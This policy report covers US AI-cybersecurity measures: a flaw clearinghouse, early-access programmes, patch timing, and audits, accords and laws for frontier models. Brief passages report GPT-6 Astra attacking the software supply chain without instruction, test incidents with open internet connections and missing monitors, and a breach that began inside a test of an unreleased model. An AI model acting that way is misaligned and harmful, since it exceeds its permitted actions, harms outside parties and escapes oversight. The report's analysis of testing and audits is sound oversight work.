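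The number of flaws a thief could steal from the clearinghouse is roughly the number that arrive each week multiplied by the average number of weeks it keeps the details of each one. If Gold Eagle confirmed 360 flaws a week, as in the earlier example, and kept each for 13 weeks while the vendor worked on a patch, it would hold about 4,680 at any time. If it passed the details to the vendor and deleted its own copy after two weeks, it would hold about 720. The vendors would still have the rest, but a thief would have to break into many companies to collect them. Early deletion would, however, prevent officials from helping a vendor that lost the file or wanted a second opinion.

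Dividing the clearinghouse's database into compartments can make a breach more likely but a total loss much less likely. If a single database has a 5 per cent chance of a breach each year, replacing it with ten equal databases, each with the same independent risk, would raise the chance of at least one breach to about 40 per cent. The average loss would stay at 5 per cent of the flaws a year, but the chance of losing them all would fall almost to zero. Dividing the database is therefore worthwhile if losing everything would be far worse than ten small leaks, but the advantage disappears if one administrator's password opens all ten.

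The clearinghouse could also split each record, for instance by storing the description in one system and the trigger file in another. An attacker who needed both would have to break into two systems. If the chance of breaking into each were 5 per cent, the chance of breaking into both would be 0.25 per cent. Analysts need both parts to check a flaw, but the clearinghouse should combine them only for the people working on that case. This need-to-know access would also limit the damage from a single stolen account, like the one in Mozilla's case.

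Hashes, the fingerprints that Anthropic published for its unpatched flaws, are more useful for proving what a finder knew than for spotting duplicates, because two companies that describe the same flaw in different words produce different hashes. If both hashed only a standard label, such as the name of the faulty function, the hashes would match, but an attacker could identify the function by hashing the name of every function in the library. This would take a computer less than a second for a library with 10,000 functions. Mixing a secret key, held outside the database, into each hash would prevent this attack.

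Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs VINCE, offers some institutional protection. It is a federally funded research centre, so it must stay free of conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private industry. K&L Gates considers that structure well suited to holding sensitive information for companies. But the institute's official sponsor is the War Department, which also contains the NSA.

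### When the government may keep a flaw

Federal agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it secret for spying, law enforcement or military use. The White House published the current charter in November 2017. An agency submits a newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known to an executive secretariat, along with a recommendation. Other agencies then state their interest and try to agree. If they cannot, a board votes, with members from the intelligence and defence agencies and from civilian departments, including the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security. They weigh how widely people use the product, how likely an attacker is to find the flaw and how much intelligence it could yield. Every year, they must reconsider each flaw they have kept secret.

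The charter makes the NSA the secretariat. The agency defends American military systems and also exploits flaws in foreign ones, so it administers a process in which it has one of the largest stakes. It has a legitimate case for keeping some flaws secret, since a vendor's patch would protect foreign spies and terrorists as well as Americans. The main argument for disclosure is what happened with a Windows flaw that the NSA reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft patched it in March 2017, but many users had not installed the update when hackers published the NSA's exploit in April. A month later, attackers used the exploit to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world, disrupting British hospitals.

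The government does not appear to have said whether flaws submitted to Gold Eagle go through this process. The charter's general terms could cover them, because the Treasury or CISA would hold a flaw that is new and not public. But under the charter, agreements with private partners can also restrict what the government does with a flaw, so a participation agreement could determine whether the process applies. CISA set a precedent in a 2020 directive on how civilian agencies should receive reports about their own systems, by promising not to submit flaws it handled under the directive to the process.

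The number of submissions is another reason to doubt that each one gets a full review. Officials reported that the process led to the disclosure of 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which the government had withheld in earlier years. They did not say how many it was still withholding. Gold Eagle's rate of 360 flaws a week would come to almost 19,000 a year, far too many for a board of senior officials to discuss.

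An exemption would not fully protect a company that reports a flaw. No board could formally decide to keep the flaw secret, but an NSA employee who read the submission could still use it in the weeks before a patch. The 2015 Act offers a better argument against such use. Its section 1504, as published on govinfo, limits what agencies may do with information they receive under the Act. The main permitted use is for a "cybersecurity purpose", which the U.S. Code defines as protecting an information system. Breaking into a foreign network does not easily fit that definition. However, the section also permits agencies to use the information to respond to specific threats of death or serious economic harm. A determined lawyer might stretch that provision, and outsiders would have little chance of discovering a violation.

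### What earlier schemes achieved

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing sends threat data between computers without human handling. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security shared 300,000 unclassified indicators and defensive measures with companies in 2017 and 12 million in 2020. But the department's inspector general found in 2024 that between 2020 and 2022 the number of participants fell by 56 per cent, from 304 to 135, and the number of indicators fell by 93 per cent. The much larger fall in indicators suggests that a few heavy contributors had supplied most of the data. The inspector general attributed much of that fall to one federal agency that had stopped sharing.

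The 2015 Act was in force throughout that decline. Legal protection may persuade a company to start sharing, but it did not keep participants who saw too little benefit. Daniel says CISA has also issued fewer alerts since autumn 2025, which he attributes to cuts to its staff and budget. A company that reports flaws to Gold Eagle and hears nothing back will also have reason to stop reporting them.

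Companies in a single industry run their own information sharing and analysis centres, which depend less on federal staffing. The food and agriculture centre counted 167 reported ransomware incidents in its sector in 2023 and 295 in 2025. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Urges USDA and FDA to Step Up Food Sector Cyber Preparedness*, the two federal agencies responsible for that sector did not give CISA the continuous threat information the law requires, and both blamed a lack of resources. An industry centre could collect reports of flaws from small companies and submit them without naming the source, which would also ease the companies' fear of regulators.

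CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, formed in 2021, brings officials together with technology and security companies to plan for attacks and respond to them. It is harder to evaluate because it mainly produces discussion. A list of members does not show how many contribute, and neither would a list of companies that had joined Gold Eagle.

### Terms for a participation agreement

A contract can fill some of the gaps in the Act, but it binds only the parties that sign it. The government can agree to limit its own use of a report, but a contract cannot stop a customer from suing the bank or exempt rival companies from antitrust law. Those protections need a statute, so contracts could not replace them if the Act lapsed. Companies should still ask for the following terms.

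- **Legal status.** The agreement should say which submissions count as reports through the Homeland Security process, and keep the government's promises of confidentiality in force if the Act expires.
- **Use.** Agencies may use a submission only to check the flaw, warn those at risk and get it fixed. The agreement should rule out intelligence and offensive use, including before a patch exists, and exempt submissions from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.
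- **Access.** It should list the organisations whose staff can read a submission. Bank supervisors should not be among them, even those inside the Treasury.
- **Storage.** It should set a date for deleting trigger files and exploits, and allow the clearinghouse to keep a keyed hash and basic statistics afterwards.
- **Breaches.** The clearinghouse should tell the reporter and the vendor within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, so that they can rush out a patch or take systems offline.
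- **Disclosure.** The reporter should keep the right to tell the vendor directly, and to publish after an agreed delay if the vendor does nothing.
- **Feedback.** The reporter should learn whether the flaw was real, whether someone else had already reported it and when a patch came out.
- **Remedies.** The June order gives companies no right to sue over it, so the agreement needs its own procedure for complaints and an independent audit of who opened each file.

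## Early-access partners and the time defenders need to patch

A software flaw is dangerous while attackers could find it and users have not installed a fix. Early access to a covered model can shorten that period by letting defenders search their software for flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. How much it helps depends on who gets the model and whether they can patch before similar models reach everyone else.

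### How review could feed the clearinghouse

In the simplest arrangement, government testers would spend part of their 30 days running a covered model on widely used software and send every flaw they found to Gold Eagle. Trusted partners would do the same once they had the model. The clearinghouse would check the reports and pass them to vendors. The developer would release the model more widely after vendors had patched most of the serious flaws.

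Trump did not order any of this, though three clauses in the White House text come close. Section 2(c)(iii), on security tools for operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities, is the only clause outside section 3 that mentions covered models, and it concerns access to the models, not the flaws they find. Section 2(d), which creates the clearinghouse, mentions neither the review nor trusted partners. Section 3(b)(iii), on choosing trusted partners, does not require them to report what they find. No clause delays wider release until flaws are patched, and section 3(c) bars officials from using section 3 to require such a delay.

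The Treasury, the NSA and CISA work on both the review and the clearinghouse, so they could connect the two without a new order. The unpublished framework may already do this. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in July that the clearinghouse includes developers of open-source models, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. Open-weight models reportedly fall outside the review, so the clearinghouse could receive reports of flaws found with models that no official has examined.

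If the American tests resemble the British ones, they use simulated networks with weaknesses that the testers planted, so finding them gives vendors nothing to fix. To find real flaws, testers would also have to scan real software, in a month that already leaves little time for expert work. Developers and partners are better placed to do most of that scanning.

### Who has received early access

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest example. In April Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits to the roughly 50 organisations that first received Mythos Preview. On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and many vendors whose code other organisations depend on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security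 requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not name the new members, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes them:

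- Defense Access is for investigating incidents, studying malware and confirming flaws. Companies, small operators and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply.
- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the customer has permission to test. Individual researchers cannot apply.
- Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions and covers systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government, but existing Glasswing members move to this tier without a new review for the models they already use.

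The access tier makes a large difference to what a customer can do. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Without approved access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 attempts and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34.

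OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August, according to *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026). The higher tier, Daybreak Red, is for work such as penetration testing (authorised attacks on a customer's own systems). On 5 November OpenAI gave selected Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to find and fix flaws. The company said it would extend access to the rest of the tier over the following weeks.

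### What they found and how much they fixed

According to Anthropic, Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in about a month. By October, the company had counted 129,000 verified flaws of all severities for April to July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey (CNA, *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that 33 partners answered and that over 9,300 patches had come out.

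The security company VulnCheck has tracked the open-source part separately, using Anthropic's public ledger of its findings. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that on 2 November the ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed.

| What the count covers | Flaws | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers by 22 May | 530 | 75 (14%) |
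| Flaws that surveyed partners and Anthropic had verified by October | About 135,000 | Over 9,300 patches (about 7%) |
| All findings in Anthropic's ledger on 2 November | 37,966 | 217 (0.6%) |

The percentages measure different things. One patch can fix several flaws, so the 7 per cent may be too low. The 0.6 per cent is not really a patching rate, because the ledger's total includes many findings Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone. VulnCheck also found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Vendors usually publish a CVE together with a fix, so the ledger has probably missed many fixes.

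Even so, the ledger gained almost 12,000 findings between early September and early November, but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, calls the result a staggering failure. The security writer Bruce Schneier was already suspicious of the May figures, objecting in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but it could say how many of each partner's flaws remain open. In October Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

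Partners can usually fix their own code faster than they can get someone else's fixed. In three weeks, business customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that runs on a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. Fixes for open-source flaws depend on maintainers, some of whom asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Some reports were also wrong or trivial. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had yet to judge the other nine.

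OpenAI's results show a similar gap between finding and fixing. Its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, 588 of the Linux flaws were previously unknown, and OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* puts the cost of the Linux work at $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per flaw. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) says Mozilla had released fixes for "many" of the Firefox flaws, so a claim relayed in the Vanguard article that owners had patched everything seems too optimistic.

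### Criteria that outsiders could check

Trump's order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that political favour could influence the choice. Officials already have a say in some cases, including the preview of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Specialized Access tier. They may know things a developer does not, for example that foreign hackers have broken into an applicant's network. No evidence has emerged that politics has kept anyone out, but a rejected company would find political bias hard to prove. Published criteria would make favouritism easier to spot, especially if officials had to give each rejected applicant a reason.

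Three criteria seem relevant and testable. The first is reach, the number of people who depend on software the applicant can change. Anthropic already estimates something similar. A company that makes medical records software for 500 hospitals can protect them all with one patch, whereas a bank that scans its internal programs mostly protects itself and its customers.

Reach is of little use if the applicant cannot patch. Officials could ask each applicant for its median time over the past year from confirming a serious flaw to fixing it, and for the share of customers who had installed the fix within 30 days. An important open-source project with a slow record may need paid engineers before it needs a better model, and should not simply lose its place.

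Applicants also need good security, because every new partner gives criminals another way to reach the model. If each partner had a 1 per cent chance per year of losing control of its access, the chance of at least one loss in a given year would be about 40 per cent with 50 partners and 87 per cent with 200. An outside audit could check that the applicant uses logins that resist phishing and keeps records of what its staff ask the model to do.

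These criteria would favour large companies, which already benefit from early access. Glasswing's first members included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, and a smaller competitor without Mythos could not offer customers the same searches. The Vanguard USA also reports complaints from security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's lower tier, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Officials and developers could reduce large companies' advantage by setting an end date for exclusive access and requiring partners to promptly report flaws in other companies' products.

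Small hospitals and utilities would do badly on all three criteria, although the order names them as organisations to help. Most of them would gain little from a powerful model. A rural hospital that found a flaw in an infusion pump could not change the pump's code, and might not have anyone to investigate the result. It needs the manufacturer to have early access, and someone to install the patch without interrupting patients' treatment. The same applies to utilities. The industrial security company Dragos reported that, in a test on a mock power plant, a model found two zero-days in engineering software that handles data for protective relays, which cut the power when something goes wrong. Only the software's maker could fix those flaws.

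Developers have begun to offer this kind of help. Anthropic's October programme for critical infrastructure includes engineers who work on site. On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits, which pay for use of its models but not for staff to install patches.

### Patching against a four-to-seven-month lead

If vendors fix half of the remaining known flaws every 60 days, the share fixed after *t* days is 1 − (½)^(*t*/60). The 60-day figure is an assumption, because the public data do not give a usable rate. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws already fixed, and 455 of the 530 reported ones were still open. The ledger makes patching look too slow. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,096 findings that maintainers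 had received. If maintainers really fixed only 15 of them over the next eight weeks, fixing half would take more than 14 years, which is implausible.

Users then need time to install each patch. The last two columns of the table assume that, after a patch is released, half of the machines still unpatched receive it every 30 or 60 days. There seems to be no public data on how quickly users have installed patches for the flaws found through Glasswing.

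| Days since the report | Patch issued | Installed, if half of machines update every 30 days | Installed, if half of machines update every 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29% | 9% | 5% |
| 90 | 65% | 42% | 28% |
| 120 | 75% | 56% | 40% |
| 210 | 91% | 83% | 70% |

The 120 and 210 days correspond to UK AISI's July 2026 estimate that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap held for a new covered model, anyone could download a comparable model four to seven months later and remove its safeguards. On these assumptions, vendors would have released patches for between 75 and 91 per cent of the flaws by then, but as few as 40 per cent of the fixes might be in place after four months. An attacker may need only one flaw, and of 10,000 serious ones, 2,500 would still have no patch after four months and almost 900 after seven.

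The calculation favours defenders in one respect, because it assumes that partners report everything on the first day. If partners instead found flaws at a steady rate over four months, vendors would have patched only about 46 per cent by the end. But the lag may be longer than UK AISI's estimate, which covered two models and may not hold after a sudden jump in ability. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months.

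Government review also shortens partners' lead. If officials hold a model for 30 days before partners receive it, and an open model follows four months after the review began, partners have 90 days instead of 120, and the share of flaws patched falls from 75 to 65 per cent. The 90-day review in the May draft would have left partners 30 days and cut the share to 29 per cent. Testers could offset part of this loss by reporting real flaws during the review, which is the best argument for connecting the review to the clearinghouse.

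Developers have not waited for patches. Anthropic released Fable 5, its general-use counterpart to Mythos 5, 63 days after it announced Glasswing. It had said in May that a general release depended on stronger safeguards, and it set no target for the share of flaws patched. Relying on safeguards is reasonable if they hold, but Anthropic's safeguards don't protect against misuse of a competitor's open model.

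From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to vendors, down from 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It will allow longer for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. The company argues that models increasingly find the same flaws independently, so a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for months. VulnCheck's count gives this some support, since findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to over 1,600 in November, although Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches.

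At the assumed rate, 71 per cent of serious flaws would still have no patch after 30 days, compared with 35 per cent after 90. To patch 90 per cent by the new 30-day deadline, vendors would have to fix half of the remaining flaws every nine days. A deadline may push a large company to work faster, but a volunteer maintainer may have no more time to give. If a maintainer has not answered within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. CERT/CC already does this kind of coordination through VINCE, so unanswered reports could easily go to the clearinghouse.

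Patching also takes more than one round. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing Mythos Preview in the spring, and GPT-6 Cyber still found 81 serious ones in the autumn. Partners will probably have to search the same code again whenever they get a much stronger model.

### The cryptography findings

Some weaknesses take far longer than any of these periods to remove. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. The agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". CNA reported that the White House repeated this assessment the next day, after officials met AI companies.

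The agencies did not name the companies or the algorithms. OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves in a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly told the government. The companies are withholding their methods. They said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist future quantum computers. This suggests that the weaknesses are in some of the older algorithms those standards are meant to replace, but nobody has confirmed which ones.

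Anthropic had caused some confusion on 30 November by publishing a different result, a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers said the attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The two companies say the weaknesses they reported to the government are unrelated to that work.

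Developers found a serious problem before releasing the models and warned the government first, as supporters of early review would want. But they apparently found it through their own testing, and neither the companies' statement nor press coverage of the agencies' warning mentions the framework or Gold Eagle.

The usual steps of coordinated disclosure do not fit such a weakness because no single vendor can fix it. Thousands of products may use the same mathematics, and their makers have to replace the algorithm in each one. Owners may have to replace equipment that has cryptography built into its hardware. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up the change, and to isolate and monitor systems they could not fix at once. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the agency suggests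 stronger versions of established methods as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change.

OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. If they finish at the end of June 2027, they will have taken almost seven months from their announcement, about as long as the upper estimate of the open-weight lag. They are among the organisations best able to move quickly. A separate order Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish.

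Secrecy is therefore both more necessary than usual and harder to maintain. If the companies told every affected organisation which method is weak, attackers would find out too. But without that information, a hospital or utility cannot work out which of its machines to replace first. The announcement may also encourage other researchers to look for the same weakness. The companies respond, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

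The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they have the means. Replacing the algorithm cannot protect the copies they have already taken, however quickly organisations act.

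## Audits, accords and laws that could make review binding

The June order cannot make a developer submit a model for review. Other measures could, or could at least make the developer show that it has properly examined the model itself. They range from a signed promise with no penalty to a European law with fines in the hundreds of millions.

### The accord of 29 September

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies working on frontier models:

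- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, during training and in use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

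Earlier voluntary commitments did not clearly outlast the Biden administration. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep the commitments they had made to Biden, and only some explicitly said they would (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). The companies had made progress on security testing by then, but it was unclear whether the commitments were the reason.

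On 3 December the White House announced deadlines, CNA reported. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, a weaker commitment than the others. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor, but CNA's account mentions no duty to publish the auditor's findings.

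A company that broke its commitments could still face Federal Trade Commission action over false claims about its audits. Complying with the accord also carries legal risk, because the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

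### Auditing a company and testing a model

A government tester gives a model a task, such as breaking into a simulated network, and records whether it succeeds. An auditor, who might never run the model, compares what a company does with what it has promised or what the law requires. For example, if a company's rules require staff to cut off the internet during cyber tests, the auditor would choose some past tests, read their network logs and find out who would have received an alarm.

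A company can therefore pass an audit with a dangerous model if its rules allow the model's release and it followed them. A test, rather than an audit, showed GPT-6 Astra attacking the software supply chain without being instructed to. But an audit could have found the open internet connections and missing monitors behind several of the July incidents, which a hacking benchmark would not have revealed.

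Auditors usually check only a sample, so they can easily miss rare failures. If a company ran 400 cyber tests in a year and left the internet connected in 20 of them, an auditor who picked 40 at random would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it happened in only two tests, the chance would be 19 per cent. A single bad test can harm an outsider, so an auditor also needs to check any automatic block that applies to every test.

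Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said on 1 December that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures and against which standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He suggested building on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Under the accord, the companies will largely write the standard themselves.

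### Conditions on federal purchasing

A president can attach conditions to what agencies buy without a new statute. In July 2025, Trump used Executive Order 14319 to tell agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A similar rule could let agencies buy a covered model only after its developer had submitted it for review.

The rule would apply to companies that sell to the government, and government testers would do the checking. A company that refused would lose the sale. One that falsely certified that it had complied could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

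Trump would need to tie the rule to the government's needs as a buyer. The main purchasing statute, from 1949, lets a president set policies for economy and efficiency, and several courts held that Biden exceeded it when he required contractors' employees to be vaccinated. A security test of the product itself has a much closer link to the purchase. But the rule would not affect a company with no federal customers, or an open-weight model that an agency downloads for free.

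### What the laws require

The table compares the main laws with the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives.

| Law or bill | Who is covered | Main duties | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | State emergency office and Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
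| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | New office in the financial services department; Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315, in stages from 1 January 2027 | Mainly large frontier developers | Much the same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Independent auditor, state emergency agency and Attorney General | Civil penalties, with a separate maximum for repeat violations |
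| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in autumn 2026 | AI auditors | Go through a state validation process | The state | Unclear from law firms' summaries |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Transparency and incident reports; audits and outside verification for the upper tiers | Auditors, licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
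| EU AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Documentation; for the most capable models, testing and risk reduction | European Commission | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### State laws

Illinois went furthest. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. The audits and the safety framework they check begin on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also sets rules for publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), so the public should learn more from these audits than the accord guarantees.

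Illinois's law also covers models that developers have not shared with anyone outside the company. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains that large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. Officials would have some warning of a model like Mythos Preview while its developer was still the only user. However, that warning would rest on the developer's own assessment, and none of the three states' laws appears to let officials test a model or hold back its release.

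California's two newest laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, create a process to validate AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state, and SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. The final laws may differ. The firm names only Illinois as requiring safety audits, so California probably regulates auditors without requiring developers to hire them.

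Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all of them. The administration has tried to stop such laws. In February the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican legislator's similar bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill died. Trump had ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replies that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and he is right that an executive order cannot repeal them. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law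 conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, and Congress has passed no general AI law that could create such a conflict.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes its three tiers. Every developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Large developers would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to retain an "independent verification organization" (IVO) licensed by Commerce. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* puts roughly five companies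 in that tier.

Besides auditing, an IVO would have access to unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This standard is hard to apply because two competent IVOs could agree on every test result and still disagree about how much a medical discovery is worth against a small chance of disaster.

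If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The risk would have to involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic had none of these protections when Commerce cut off two of its models under export law in June.

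The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have prevented the June directive, which Lutnick based on a different risk, foreign military intelligence. To rule out similar directives, Congress would have to say how the new procedure affects export controls.

Under the bill, private verifiers would examine the strongest models and officials would act on their reports, but the government would not have to test a model before its release. Senator Mark Warner's plan for NIST to lead model testing and verification comes closer to compulsory government review, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). So does the mandatory review bill that two House members introduced in November.

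The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November but had not become law, and Trahan was rewriting it. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. According to a summary she released on 19 November, the new version would override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. It would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not endorsed the changes, and as of 29 November Trahan had not published the full text. If Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January, its sponsors must reintroduce it.

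Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, according to Duball, and could veto a bill. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. At the panel Keith covered, Butler said he did not expect a comprehensive law within a year.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after certain incidents, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill's definitions cover only systems offered to others and only incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging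 Face breach, but the bill might not cover that breach, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has most of the powers that American lawmakers are debating. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a model if the company's documents are not enough to show that it complies, or to investigate an EU-wide risk. The Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code, and can appoint outside experts for the evaluation.

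Under Article 93 the Commission can then ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses access or ignores such a request. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Unlike the American reviewers, the Commission has no routine 30-day examination before release, so it might not act until a dangerous model had reached customers. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is unclear how far the Commission has used its new powers in their first four months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice in 2025 that helps them show compliance, but Meta refused to sign it.

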